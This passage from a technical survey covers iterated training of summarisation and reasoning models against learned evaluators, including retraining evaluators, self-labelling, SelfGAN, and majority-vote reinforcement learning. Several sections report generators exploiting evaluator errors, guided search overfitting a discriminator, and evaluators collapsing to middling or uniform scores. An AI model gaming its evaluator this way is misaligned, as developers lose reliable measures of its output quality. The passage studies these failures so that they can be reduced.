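| at least three pass | 86% | 6% | 7% |

The stricter rule produces much cleaner data, but almost all of it comes from sources that the generator already handles well. Correcting the candidates for hard sources, as in FenCE, or having people check a sample of them would keep more of the cases that the generator can learn from.

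Finally, each round leaves fewer sources with both consistent and inconsistent candidates. Suppose half the candidates are consistent at first, the same evaluator picks the winners each round with constant error rates, and the generator learns perfectly from those winners. Then 82% of candidates are consistent after one round and 95% after two. With four candidates per source, the share of sources that have both kinds falls from 88% to 55% and then to 18%. Only those sources can provide a correct preference pair. In GRPO, the generator learns nothing from four outputs with equal scores, because each output gets a weight of zero.

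Some of that decline reflects improvement in the generator. The rest can come from a generator that has narrowed to one way of writing and makes the same error in all its candidates. Training on several winners per source may help prevent this. In FenCE, using only the best biography as the winner gave 62.9% correct facts, compared with 65.4% for the top three. A higher sampling temperature also gives the evaluator more to choose from, and Roit and colleagues found that it raised entailment scores but lowered ROUGE. Variation in how well the source supports the candidates matters more than variation in wording, since the two top beams that Ye and colleagues paired were nearly identical and still made good training data. A useful check before each round is therefore to have people label the candidates for a few dozen sources and count how many sources have both consistent and inconsistent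 ones. If almost none do, more candidates or harder sources will help more than another round on the same data.

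## Retraining the evaluator with labels from outside the loop

As a generator is trained against an evaluator, its outputs gradually stop resembling the examples the evaluator learned from. Suppose the original generator's typical error is to report an undecided matter as settled, as in candidate A. An evaluator trained on such outputs becomes good at catching that error. After a few rounds the generator rarely makes it, but may have started to invent reasons instead, as in "Harwick council will close the Mill Lane pool because of falling visitor numbers." If few of the evaluator's training examples contained invented reasons, its score for this summary is little better than a guess, and training reinforces such errors whenever they happen to score high.

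*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the same problem in reward models trained on human preferences. The usual remedy is to retrain the evaluator on newly labeled outputs, which is step 4 of the loop. The main difficulty is deciding where to get the labels.

### How much a fixed evaluator loses

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation*, measured what happens to an evaluator that stays fixed. Their evaluator, which they call a ranker, learns to prefer candidates that resemble a human-written reference. The generator, a version of BART, samples several summaries of each article, and the ranker learns to rank the one with the highest ROUGE score above those with the lowest. The generator then trains by reinforcement learning on the sum of the ranker's score and the ROUGE score.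 The two models take turns training until neither improves.

For comparison, Shen and colleagues trained another generator against a ranker they had fully trained beforehand and then left unchanged. The table gives the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on CNN/DM before and after a ranker chose among 16 beams.

| Generator | Top beam | Ranker's choice | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
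| Original BART | 35.45 | 36.69 | 1.24 |
| Trained against a fixed ranker | 36.42 | 36.46 | 0.04 |
| Trained with a retrained ranker | 37.93 | 38.57 | 0.64 |

Reranking with an early ranker improved the original generator's summaries by 1.24 points. Reranking with the fixed ranker added only 0.04 points for the generator trained against it. Better candidates leave less room for improvement, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained ranker still added 0.64 points on a stronger generator. The rankers in the first two rows were trained somewhat differently, so the drop from 1.24 to 0.04 is only approximate.

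The fixed ranker's scores also moved increasingly far from the ROUGE scores they were supposed to reflect, while the retrained ranker's stayed within a steady range. After about 1,000 training steps, the generator with the fixed ranker began to write increasingly similar candidates, which did not happen with the retrained ranker.

### What different labels teach

The experiment shows that retraining keeps an evaluator useful for predicting its labels. Whether retraining reduces hallucination depends on what those labels measure. Suppose the human reference for the Harwick article is again "Harwick council will close and sell the Mill Lane pool." Here are three ways to label the reference and the four candidates. ROUGE-1 is the usual F1 score, which also penalizes words that are not in the reference.

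| Text | Writer | ROUGE-1 | Supported by the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Person | – | No |
| A (will sell the site) | Machine | 0.91 | No |
| D (will decide in March) | Machine | 0.74 | Yes |
| C (opened in 1964) | Machine | 0.73 | No |
| B (has voted to close) | Machine | 0.67 | Yes |

With ROUGE labels, A would be the positive example and B, which the article fully supports, would be a negative one. With labels for who wrote each text, the evaluator would learn to prefer the unsupported reference to all four candidates. Both kinds of label need no annotation if the collection comes with references. The labels in the last column are the relevant ones, but someone has to compare each text with the article to produce them.

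Matching references may still improve consistency on collections whose references are reliable. On CNN/DM, raters for Shen and colleagues compared 100 summaries from the jointly trained generator with those from the original BART. They judged the new summary more consistent with the article in 61 cases and the original in 32. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is hard to interpret because raters in the study by Wan and colleagues had found 98% of BART's summaries on the same collection fully faithful. Few summaries should therefore have differed in hallucinations, and Shen and colleagues' raters may have been expressing a more general preference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retraining the ranker, because nobody rated the generator trained against a fixed ranker.

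### Learning to recognize human writing

Two systems from 2020 and 2021 label text as written by a person or a machine. Their evaluator, a discriminator, estimates the probability D that a person wrote a given summary of a given article. Retraining it takes no human effort, because every new generator output can be labeled machine-written automatically.

The earlier system, Discriminative Adversarial Search, leaves the generator unchanged and uses the discriminator in beam search. At each step the discriminator scores the ten most probable partial summaries, and the search keeps those with the highest

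score(y) = log P(y | x) + α · log D(x, y)

After a round of guided search, the developers retrain the discriminator to distinguish the new summaries from the human references.

The larger the weight α, the smaller the difference in the discriminator's scores needed to change the search. In the earlier Harwick example, the generator gave "sell" a log-probability 1.2 higher than "decide" as the next word. With α = 1, the discriminator would have to rate the "decide" version 3.3 times as likely to be human to reverse the order. With α = 5, a ratio of 1.3 would be enough, so much smaller errors in the discriminator's scores can reverse it. Scialom and colleagues tested this with BLEU-1, another measure of word overlap with a reference. The score was 27.7 without a discriminator. At α = 5, it fell to 24.3 with the original discriminator, but only to 27.5 with a retrained one.

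For their main test, they used α = 1 and a stronger generator trained on CNN/DM. They also applied that generator to the Reddit posts in TL;DR, training only a new discriminator. The middle three columns of the table give the difference from human summaries, so values near zero are best.

| | Extra length (tokens) | Extra repetition (points) | Missing novelty (points) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
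| **CNN/DM** | | | | |
| Beam search | 45.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 42.98 |
| Original discriminator | 29.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 42.90 |
| Retrained discriminator | 16.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 44.05 |
| **TL;DR** | | | | |
| Beam search | 13.1 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 18.76 |
| Original discriminator | 10.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 18.19 |
| Retrained discriminator | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 19.76 |

Repetition is the share of three-word sequences that occur more than once in a summary, and novelty is the share that do not appear in the source. The original discriminator slightly lowered ROUGE-1 on both collections, and the retrained one raised it by about a point. This is good evidence that retraining made the discriminator a better guide to human style. But Scialom and colleagues did not measure whether the articles supported the summaries, so the gain in novelty may or may not have brought more unsupported claims. An entailment classifier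 tends to reward copying, whereas this discriminator rewards new wording, which can introduce such claims.

Another of their experiments suggests that the discriminator made limited use of whether the article supported the summary. They trained a second discriminator on the summaries alone. It was less accurate than the first, but the gap began to shrink after about 40 tokens. Beyond 60 tokens, the average length of a human summary, the summary-only discriminator improved quickly. It could evidently identify many machine summaries by features such as length and repetition, which are visible without the source. An evaluator of support would need the article, because without it the evaluator could judge only how plausible a claim sounds.

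#### Training the generator as well

*To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), by the same five researchers, extends the method to the generator. It introduces SelfGAN, a variant of the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce outputs that a discriminator classifies as real. Text GANs usually use the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes training unstable. SelfGAN instead uses the discriminator to produce better examples for the generator to imitate.

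```
Given: generator G, discriminator D, sources with human references
For each source x and its reference r, over several passes:
  1. Write an output s with G, using D to guide the search.
  2. Train G to make s more probable.
  3. Train D to label r as human and s as machine.
```

The generator first trains on the references in the usual way. After that, it trains only on the guided output s. The discriminator trains on the same outputs, so its training data always includes the generator's latest and most human-looking text.

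Step 1 can use any guided search. The best results came from a tree search similar to the one described earlier, with 50 simulations per token. Unlike beam search, it can abandon a poor beginning and return to another. Training with it on CNN/DM took 26 hours, compared with about two hours for ordinary training of the same small model.

### Where such a loop converges

Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation*, proved that a modified version of this loop converges. Let p*(y) be the probability that a person would write the text y, and p(y) the probability that the current generator would. The best possible discriminator gives

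D(y) = p*(y) / (p*(y) + p(y))

and the generator's next target is its current distribution multiplied by D:

new p(y) = p(y) · D(y) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Repeating this makes p converge to p*. The proof assumes that both models can represent any distribution they need to, that each reaches its optimum in every round, and that the original generator gives nonzero probability to every text a person might write.

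The generator thus ends up writing as people do, including their unsupported claims. Suppose each article has only two possible summaries, one supported and one not. Raters found about 76% of a sample of XSum's references unsupported, so suppose also that people write the unsupported summary 76% of the time, and that the generator starts at 50%. In the first round, D is 0.60 for the unsupported summary and 0.32 for the supported one. The generator's share of unsupported summaries rises to 65%, then to 71% and 74%, and settles at 76%. The loop has converged in line with the theorem, and the generator's hallucination rate is now about 1.5 times its starting rate.

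Multiplying by the current p is important for stability. If the target depended only on the discriminator, a generator that had already reached p* would move away from it in the next round. At p*, the best discriminator scores every text 0.5, so the target would treat all texts, including nonsense, as equally good. Lamprier and colleagues use this extreme case to argue that methods like SelfGAN can be unstable. SelfGAN avoids the worst of this instability because its generator limits which texts the discriminator scores.

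The argument also shows why retraining an evaluator can keep a loop from amplifying the evaluator's preferences without limit. Suppose a fixed evaluator scores a literal summary 0.99 and an equally well-supported rewording 0.80. In every round in which the generator learns p · E exactly, the odds of the literal summary over the rewording rise by a factor of 1.24. After ten rounds they have risen by a factor of 8.4, and they keep growing. The retrained discriminator's preferences weaken as the generator approaches p*, because the two distributions become harder to tell apart. A consistency evaluator would behave this way only if its new labels trained it to give equally well-supported summaries equal scores.

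A second theorem drops the assumption of a perfect discriminator. Let η be the typical probability that the discriminator gives to the right label, computed as a geometric mean, separately for human and machine texts, and taken for whichever is lower. If η is above 0.5 and the generator learns its target exactly, the KL divergence from p* to p falls in that round by at least

log(η / (1 − η))

For η = 0.6 this is 0.41. The discriminator therefore only has to do better than guessing, which it can do until the generator's texts become indistinguishable from human ones. Real systems satisfy neither theorem exactly, because they take a few approximate training steps per round. On CNN/DM, the new method scored 37.1 in ROUGE-L, slightly above SelfGAN's 36.7. Lamprier and colleagues report only measures of overlap, so the experiments do not show whether the method affects hallucination.

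### Looking human and being supported

SelfGAN's evaluation includes human ratings of consistency and a second, held-out discriminator. The original discriminator was trained only on the baseline generator's beam search outputs. The held-out one was trained on outputs from all the systems in the comparison, and no system used it for training or search. The table gives the percentage of generated questions and summaries that each discriminator classified as human-written. Three professional English speakers rated 300 summaries from 1 to 5.

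| Generator and search | Questions: original | Questions: held-out | Summaries: original | Summaries: held-out | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, beam search | 15.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Baseline, guided | 33.5% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 11.8% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| SelfGAN, beam search | 34.1% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 12.7% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| SelfGAN, guided | 39.9% | 26.2% | 23.3% | 15.3% | 3.9 | 4.2 |

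Guiding the baseline's search raised the acceptance rate for questions by 18.3 points on the guiding discriminator but by only 5.6 points on the held-out one. For summaries, the gains were 11.2 and 3.4 points. In both cases, about 70% of the apparent gain was specific to the guiding discriminator. Part of the gap may arise because the held-out discriminator had been trained to recognize guided outputs, but the guided search had clearly overfitted its evaluator, even without any training of the generator.

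The further gains from SelfGAN's training carried over to the held-out discriminator much better. When both systems used guided search, SelfGAN's acceptance rate for questions was 6.4 points higher than the baseline's on the original discriminator and 5.6 points higher on the held-out one. For summaries, it was 3.5 points higher on both. These results would be expected if retraining corrected errors that the search had been exploiting. But the comparison does not prove that retraining was the cause, because the generator and discriminator changed together and SelfGAN's search used the updated discriminator instead of the original.

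Human raters found a different problem. Guiding the baseline's search lowered the consistency rating from 3.9 to 3.4, a highly significant drop, even though the held-out discriminator accepted more of the summaries. Overfitting cannot explain a rise on both discriminators. The guided summaries looked more human in the respects that the discriminators measured, and raters found them more coherent and relevant. However, the articles supported less of their content.

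SelfGAN with plain beam search scored 4.0 for consistency, not significantly different from the baseline's 3.9. It beat the baseline in coherence, fluency and relevance, so training on guided outputs passed on their advantages without their loss of consistency. Perhaps the generator learned what most of the guided summaries had in common, such as better structure, and not their individual errors. The experiment gives no evidence that the method reduces hallucination. It also shows that using a held-out evaluator doesn't help if it measures the wrong property.

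Shen and colleagues also found that human texts can be poor positive examples even when the goal is only to match them. When they trained the ranker with the reference as the positive example instead of the generator's best candidate, the generator's average ROUGE fell from 37.93 to 36.82. Reranking lowered it further, to 35.63. The ranker had apparently learned to separate references from machine text, which does not help it choose between two machine texts. A consistency evaluator could likewise learn to separate human from machine text if its supported examples came from people and its unsupported ones from the generator. Developers should therefore take both kinds of example from the generator's outputs.

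The choice of negatives also mattered. Using the candidates with the lowest ROUGE scores worked best, at 37.93, while random negatives gave 35.92 and the highest-scoring candidates gave 35.49. ROUGE is a rough measure, so a small difference in score between two good candidates is mostly noise. Preference training with an unreliable evaluator needed clearly different pairs for the same reason.

### Pooling labels and restarting the generator

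Once developers have suitable labels, they must decide what to keep from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared the options for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the evaluator learns from people's choices between two responses. Repeated human labeling would have been expensive, so they simulated people's choices with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. The generator had 410 million parameters, and the evaluators had 70 million or 160 million.

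In each of four rounds, the latest generator wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new evaluator on these choices and then trained the generator against it. They repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds and measured the results with the gold model.

| What to carry over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
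| Labels | Newest only; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round; all labels | All labels clearly best |
| Evaluator | Newest; average or lowest score of all; average of their weights | Little difference for small evaluators |
| Generator's starting point | Original model; latest model; a blend of the two | Original model most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the generator had moved a KL distance of about 200 from its starting point. After four rounds with a restarted generator, the collapse did not occur under any of the methods for combining the labels. A distance of 200 is far larger than 3.62, the upper bound for choosing the best of 100 samples. The KL penalty was also very weak, with β at only 0.0001. The experiment therefore tests the evaluator much more severely than a few rounds of careful imitation would.

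Pooling all the labels gave higher gold scores than the alternatives, especially at distances between 50 and 200. Old labels may preserve the evaluator's ability to recognize old errors, or the evaluator may have benefited from having 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. The sampling option helps distinguish these explanations because it draws on every round but keeps the total at 1,000. It did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit probably came from quantity. Pooling is still the obvious choice, because the old labels are already available and reusing them only makes the evaluator's training longer.

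#### Why starting again helps

Restarting the generator means training the original model against the newest evaluator in each round, and discarding the previous round's generator once it has supplied outputs to label. This worked better than the alternatives. When each round continued from the latest generator, a model that had overfitted in the second round never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Continued training also made the outputs less varied, which left a better evaluator with less to select from. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement, but did not fix the runs that had overfitted badly.

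Restarting the generator removes whatever it learned from the previous evaluator's mistakes. As it trains, a restarted generator again produces the kinds of output it produced in earlier rounds, so the evaluator has to be reliable on those as well as on the newest ones. This is part of why old labels are useful. Wan and colleagues also restarted their summarizer each time, but trained it on summaries from the previous round's model, which may have preserved some of the effects that restarting is meant to remove.

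By the fourth round, using the average or lowest score of all past evaluators nearly matched the results of pooling labels for the larger evaluators. This could help developers who cannot keep old outputs, for example because the outputs contain medical records, but it requires running several evaluators at once.

#### When to stop

Gains flattened after three rounds for most versions, and some overfitting remained in all of them. Even with the best options, the distribution of the evaluator's scores diverged from that of the gold scores once the generator had trained for long enough.

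Further rounds of retraining become pointless once the evaluator is "performatively stable", meaning that retraining it on the outputs of a generator optimized against it would produce the same evaluator. Repeated retraining converges to such an evaluator under certain conditions, including that a small change in the evaluator causes only a small change in the generator's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, since a slight change in the reward can make a very different output optimal. A loop can therefore keep moving from one kind of error to another. Smaller generator updates and a stronger tether should help, although Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

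#### What carries over to consistency

Evaluators go stale for the same reason whatever they measure, so retraining on the latest outputs should matter for consistency evaluators too. Pooling labels across rounds should transfer especially well, because a correct label for whether an article supports a given summary stays correct in later rounds. Restarting is also a reasonable default, at least when the previous round shows signs of overfitting.

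The numbers are less likely to transfer. Three rounds of 1,000 labels were enough for these small models, but a larger generator or a different tether could change how many are needed. The gold model also makes the problem easier than it is in practice. It applies the same standard to every label and can't be wrong, because it defines quality in the experiment. Human labelers can miss a subtle hallucination in a fluent summary, and a generator can learn to write errors that both they and the evaluator miss.

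Preferences also differ from consistency labels in how much information each label gives the evaluator. One of two responses to an instruction is nearly always at least slightly better, so almost every pair is informative. But if two summaries of an article are both fully supported, neither is more consistent than the other.

### Labels that a program can check

In programming and mathematics, new labels can be both cheap and accurate. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *$V_1$*, trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to act as both generator and evaluator on 24,000 programming problems. For each problem the model writes four solutions, and the system runs them on test cases. The results reward the generator and also serve as labels for the evaluator, which reads two solutions at a time and gives each a score v. If y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the evaluator's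 reward for each solution is

r = 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise

and the two rewards are averaged. Without the cutoff at 0.2, the evaluator learned to give every solution a middling score. A score of 0.5 would then earn half the maximum reward every time, but reveal nothing about which solution is correct.

Singh and colleagues also tested directly whether the evaluator needs fresh outputs. They trained a comparison model whose evaluation examples all came from eight solutions per problem that the original model had written before training began. The test cases were equally reliable for both models, so the main difference was the age of the solutions. Both models then chose among their own solutions with the same selection method and number of comparisons. The model trained on fresh solutions did better on all three coding benchmarks.

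This is the cleanest comparison of fresh and stale examples, because the source of the labels stays the same. It cannot show how much of the benefit came from better evaluation, since the same weights are used to generate and evaluate, and the generator may have improved too. Learning to evaluate does seem to help the generator. The joint model solved a larger share of problems on the first attempt than a model trained only to generate, by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points, even though it trained on half as many solutions per problem.

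Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) reuse labels in a similar way in *SPARK*, for questions with known answers, including many about images. After checking the generator's answers, they train the same model to judge those answers and correct the wrong ones. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 58.8%, compared with 55.2% when they trained only the generator. The average on four tests of judging rose from 50.0% to 54.1%. Training the model to correct answers may account for some of these gains.

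Summaries have no equivalent of a test case. Questions about a passage often have known answers, but a correct answer may not be supported by the passage. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only correct answers made a model less faithful to its source. An evaluator retrained on correctness could therefore learn to accept claims that are true but absent from the passage, such as the pool's opening date in candidate C.

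### Getting consistency labels from people

For summarization, the most direct source of outside labels is people who compare summaries with the original texts. The Harwick candidates take seconds to check, but a summary of a long medical record can take an expert many minutes, so it matters which summaries experts label.

The outputs the evaluator accepts are the most important to label, because training rewards any errors among them. In the invented example from the first section, 30 of the 730 accepted summaries contained a hallucination before training, and 250 of 850 did afterwards. Labeling a random 200 of the accepted summaries would find about eight of these errors before training and 59 afterwards. Labeling therefore finds the most errors when the generator has learned to exploit the evaluator, which is when retraining is most needed. If three people judge each summary, as in the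 study by Falke and colleagues, 200 summaries require 600 judgments per round.

An evaluator retrained only on accepted outputs could stop rejecting errors it used to catch, so developers should combine these labels with those from earlier rounds and add some rejected outputs. The rejected outputs also show whether the evaluator is rejecting supported summaries because of their wording. If it is, correcting those labels removes one incentive for the generator to copy the source text.

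This approach becomes less efficient as the loop succeeds. If only 2% of accepted summaries contain a hallucination, 200 labels will uncover about four, which is too few to teach the evaluator much. Labeling outputs on which two different evaluators disagree, or outputs from sources with many names, dates and undecided questions, should find more. Both methods oversample errors, so the labels are suitable for training the evaluator but not for estimating how often the generator hallucinates.

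## Retraining both models on labels they make themselves

Collecting human labels in every round is slow and expensive, so several systems have the models label their own training data. The simplest way is to retrain the evaluator on its own labels, but these give it no new information about the source.

### Why an evaluator learns nothing from its own verdicts

An evaluator usually trains by minimizing

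L = −t · log q − (1 − t) · log(1 − q)

where q is its score for an output and t is the label, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. The loss is lowest when q equals t. If developers use the evaluator's own score as the label, q already equals t and training changes nothing. If they first round the score to 0 or 1, training pushes scores above 0.5 towards 1 and scores below 0.5 towards 0. The evaluator becomes more confident in verdicts it would have given anyway.

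Suppose an evaluator is again unsure about invented reasons, such as falling visitor numbers for the Harwick closure, and scores them 0.6. It gives supported summaries 0.9 and all other errors less than 0.5. The developers train the generator on every summary that scores above 0.5, then retrain the evaluator on its rounded scores. If both models learn perfectly, one round has these effects:

| | Before | After |
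|---|---|---|
| Supported summaries | 60% | 86% |
| Summaries with an invented reason | 10% | 14% |
| Summaries with another error | 30% | 0% |
| Summaries the evaluator accepts | 70% | 100% |
| Evaluator's score for an invented reason | 0.6 | near 1 |

Hallucinated summaries fall from 40% to 14%, but training the generator against a fixed evaluator would have achieved the same reduction. Retraining the evaluator added no benefit and made it worse at detecting invented reasons. Before retraining, it scored summaries with invented reasons at 0.6 and those without at 0.9, so a reranker could have used the gap to avoid them. After retraining, both score near 1, and further rounds will not remove the error.

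Self-made labels can correct random errors, because training averages over many similar examples. They can correct a systematic error like this one only if they use information besides the evaluator's score for the same output. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a gold model supplied that information in every round.

### Keeping the answers on which two roles agree

A second prompt to the same model is one possible source of information. In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then labeled "7+8=15" false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, found that GPT-4's judgments matched its own answers only 76% of the time. They trained an older open model, Alpaca-30B, on the cases where answer and judgment agreed.

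A validator could agree with the generator every time by approving every answer. To prevent this, the researchers asked the generator for a wrong answer half of the time in some tasks, and in others had the validator choose between two texts in random order. They discarded every case in which the validator's verdict did not match the request. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining generator and validator responses, and used the fine-tuned model to produce data for the next round.

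| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of six tasks** | | | | |
| Agreement | 65.1% | 85.9% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Generator's score | 63.9% | 76.4% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| Validator's accuracy | 79.9% | 87.2% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| **Equation puzzles** | | | | |
| Agreement | 71.2% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Generator's accuracy | 44.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| **Trivia questions** | | | | |
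| Agreement | 79.9% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Generator's accuracy | 66.3% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 67.5% |

The first round brought a real improvement. Training on all the responses without the filter left the generator's average score at 64.2%, so the filter was responsible. But between the first and third rounds, agreement rose by another eight points while the generator's score fell by 2.5 points.

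Most of that fall came from the equation puzzles. The model receives an equation such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and has to change exactly one number on the left so that the result is 52. By the third round the generator and validator agreed 97% of the time, but the generator solved fewer than half of the puzzles, possibly because the validator receives only the new equation. It can check the sum, but not whether the generator changed more than one number, so an answer can pass validation and still fail the task.

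On trivia questions, the generator and validator shared many errors, so filtering removed few of them. At the start, the generator was right 66% of the time and the validator 65%. They agreed on 80% of the questions, and the generator's accuracy on those was only 10% higher than on the rest. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 55% of the questions, and the generator would have been right on 79% of those and 51% of the rest. After three rounds, the generator was slightly less accurate than after training on unfiltered answers, which gave 68.4%.

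Li and colleagues suggest that the generator and evaluator both improve when their strengths are complementary, and that otherwise only the weaker one improves. A weak starting model can also limit the method. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, agreement on a rewriting task rose from 61% to 82%, while the generator's score fell from 61.2% to 59.8%.

### Scoring each sentence by its own probability

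Agreement on a whole answer gives little guidance when only one sentence is wrong. GenDiE, a system for answering questions from retrieved passages, therefore trains a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write and score individual sentences. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, define a sentence's score as its average log-probability per token:

S(a) = (1/n) × Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | question, passages, earlier text)

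Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of sentence a. The three-token example from the first section has a total of −1.02, so it would score −0.34.

The probability a generator gives a text is not enough to tell whether the text is supported, since the Harwick generator gave its highest probability to an unsupported summary. GenDiE tries to make probability a better guide by training on pairs of alternative sentences for the same position. The loss raises the better sentence's probability and its odds relative to the worse one.

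In the first round, the better sentence comes from a human-written answer, and the model writes the worse one without seeing the passages. In later rounds, the model writes three alternatives for each next sentence, which produces a tree of answers. The developers pick the complete answer that best matches the known correct answers. They then pair each of its sentences with alternatives that the model scored lower at the same branching point.

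The labels are only partly self-made. Human answers provide the first round of labels. After that, known answers determine the path through the tree, and the model's own scores determine only which pairs to use along that path.

Two comparison versions help show what the self-made pairs add. One always uses human-written sentences as the better examples, and the other samples and scores whole answers instead of sentences. The table gives results from the first and third rounds on ASQA, a set of questions that need paragraph-long answers. AlignScore and an NLI model measure support, and recall is the share of known short answers that the text contains.

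| Training pairs | AlignScore | NLI support | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, self-made after round 1 | 70.2 → 73.9 | 63.0 → 68.5 | 43.1 → 44.7 |
| Sentences, always human-written | 70.2 → 71.7 | 63.0 → 64.8 | 43.1 → 42.9 |
| Whole answers, self-made after round 1 | 65.5 → 64.5 | 61.0 → 56.5 | 39.1 → 43.1 |

Training on self-made sentence pairs improved support by two to four points more than further training on human sentences did. Training on whole answers raised recall but lowered support. Li and colleagues attribute this to long answers being hard to score as a unit. Selecting by known answers may also have contributed, because an answer can contain the right facts along with unsupported ones. One answer from this version included the correct date for the first iPhone but also described it as a "game-changer", which the passages did not support.

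Another version of the second round replaced the self-scores with scores from a separate NLI model with 11 billion parameters. AlignScore reached 73.8, compared with 73.1 for self-scoring, so the model's own scores were nearly as useful. But no version ordered the pairs at random, so it is unclear how much either scorer added to the known answers.

GenDiE also uses the scores when generating text. At each step, it starts from three partial answers, generates three possible next sentences for each, and keeps the three extended answers with the best average scores. This raised AlignScore on ASQA from 73.9 with greedy decoding to 84.9, but ordinary beam search reached 82.3. The small difference is unsurprising, since both methods search for probable text.

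The researchers also tested the system on passages with deliberately altered facts, where a good answer follows the passage even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. The sentence search scored higher than beam search on both measures, but the gain was much larger on the NLI measure (69.3 to 80.7) than on AlignScore (78.5 to 80.7). No people rated the answers.

### Asking a generator for hallucinations

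Synthetic errors, like those used to train MiniCheck, get their labels from the request rather than from a judgment of the output. Yang and colleagues used such labels to train the detector in *Hallucination Self-Play*. For supported examples, they asked the original model to keep to the documents and removed answers that did not match the known ones.

They ran the detector ten times on each invented hallucination. The generator received a reward of 1 − r, where r was the share of runs in which the detector caught the error. If the detector never caught it, the reward was 0. The generator thus learned to write errors that were hard but possible to detect.

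The generator could also earn this reward by writing text with no hallucinations for the detector to find. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues required each output either to omit the known correct answer or to introduce a name or other specific detail absent from the question and documents. They also penalized refusals and evasive answers. Without the two requirements, the generator learned to write supported answers, and none of the ten they checked by hand contained a hallucination. With all the safeguards, nine of ten did, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

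These requirements also limit the kinds of error in the detector's training data. Suppose the question is which pool Harwick council will close. Candidate C gets a reward because the year 1964 appears nowhere in the article. Candidate A gets none because it names the right pool and adds no such detail. The generator would therefore get no reward for reporting undecided matters as settled, although this is a natural error for a summarizer.

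Even so, the invented errors resembled natural ones closely enough to be useful. On RAGTruth, a collection of ordinary model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations, the detector's average F1 rose from 70.1 to 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3 over three rounds. F1 combines the share of hallucinated outputs that a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. The self-play used only question answering, but F1 rose most on texts written from structured data, from 72.2 to 81.4. On summaries, it rose only from 68.5 to 70.5.

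This detector had trained on human labels from RAGTruth before self-play began, so the invented errors supplemented human labels. A simpler version of the detector, which does not write out its reasoning, scored 78.9 after training on human labels and 80.5 after one round of self-play. The choice of detector therefore made more difference than three rounds of self-play did.

The second round of self-play improved the detector only when the generator was also updated. On a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, the detector started at 82.5 and reached 83.8 and then 84.4 with an updated generator. With a fixed generator, it reached 83.3 after one round but fell to 73.6 after two, perhaps because it had overfitted that generator's particular errors. Yang and colleagues did not use their detector to train a summarizer, so its effect on the hallucination rate of a separate generator is unknown.

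### Majority votes on mathematics problems

Two 2026 studies train a model as both generator and evaluator on mathematics problems without known answers. Both build on test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model solves a problem many times and treats its most common answer as correct. The method relies on correct answers matching each other more often than wrong ones do.

Training on the vote also makes the model's answers more alike, which can make the vote's errors more harmful. Suppose 10 of 32 attempts reach the same wrong answer, 4 reach the right one and 18 reach other wrong answers. The vote rewards the 10 and penalizes the rest, so 18 of the 32 rewards are correct. If training later leads 28 attempts to the popular wrong answer, with 1 right and 3 wrong in other ways, only 3 rewards are correct. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CoVerRL* and called it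 the "consensus trap". The share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during training, while the majority answer stayed correct for about 70% of problems.

The CoVerRL system has the model check the majority answer before training on it. The model judges up to eight solutions that reach this answer, and uses the problem only if most pass. It learns to judge by treating these solutions as correct and a solution with the rarest answer as wrong, with equal numbers of judgments of each kind. It also learns to revise solutions it judged wrong.

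The balance between the two sides matters. A related method without this balance, which also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to reject every solution, and its final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero.

For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy on four tests was as follows:

| Training | First attempt | After any revision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 33.1% | 33.0% |
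| CoVerRL with a frozen verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL without filtering by the verifier | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| Full CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |

Freezing the verifier removed nearly all of the benefit. Dropping the filter but continuing to train the verifier preserved about two thirds of it, so learning to check and revise helped more than the cleaner labels did. The verifier remained weak and still accepted about 50% of incorrect solutions, down from about 78%, while rejecting about 5% of correct ones. A verifier with these error rates would raise the share of correct labels from 70% to 82%, according to the selection formula.

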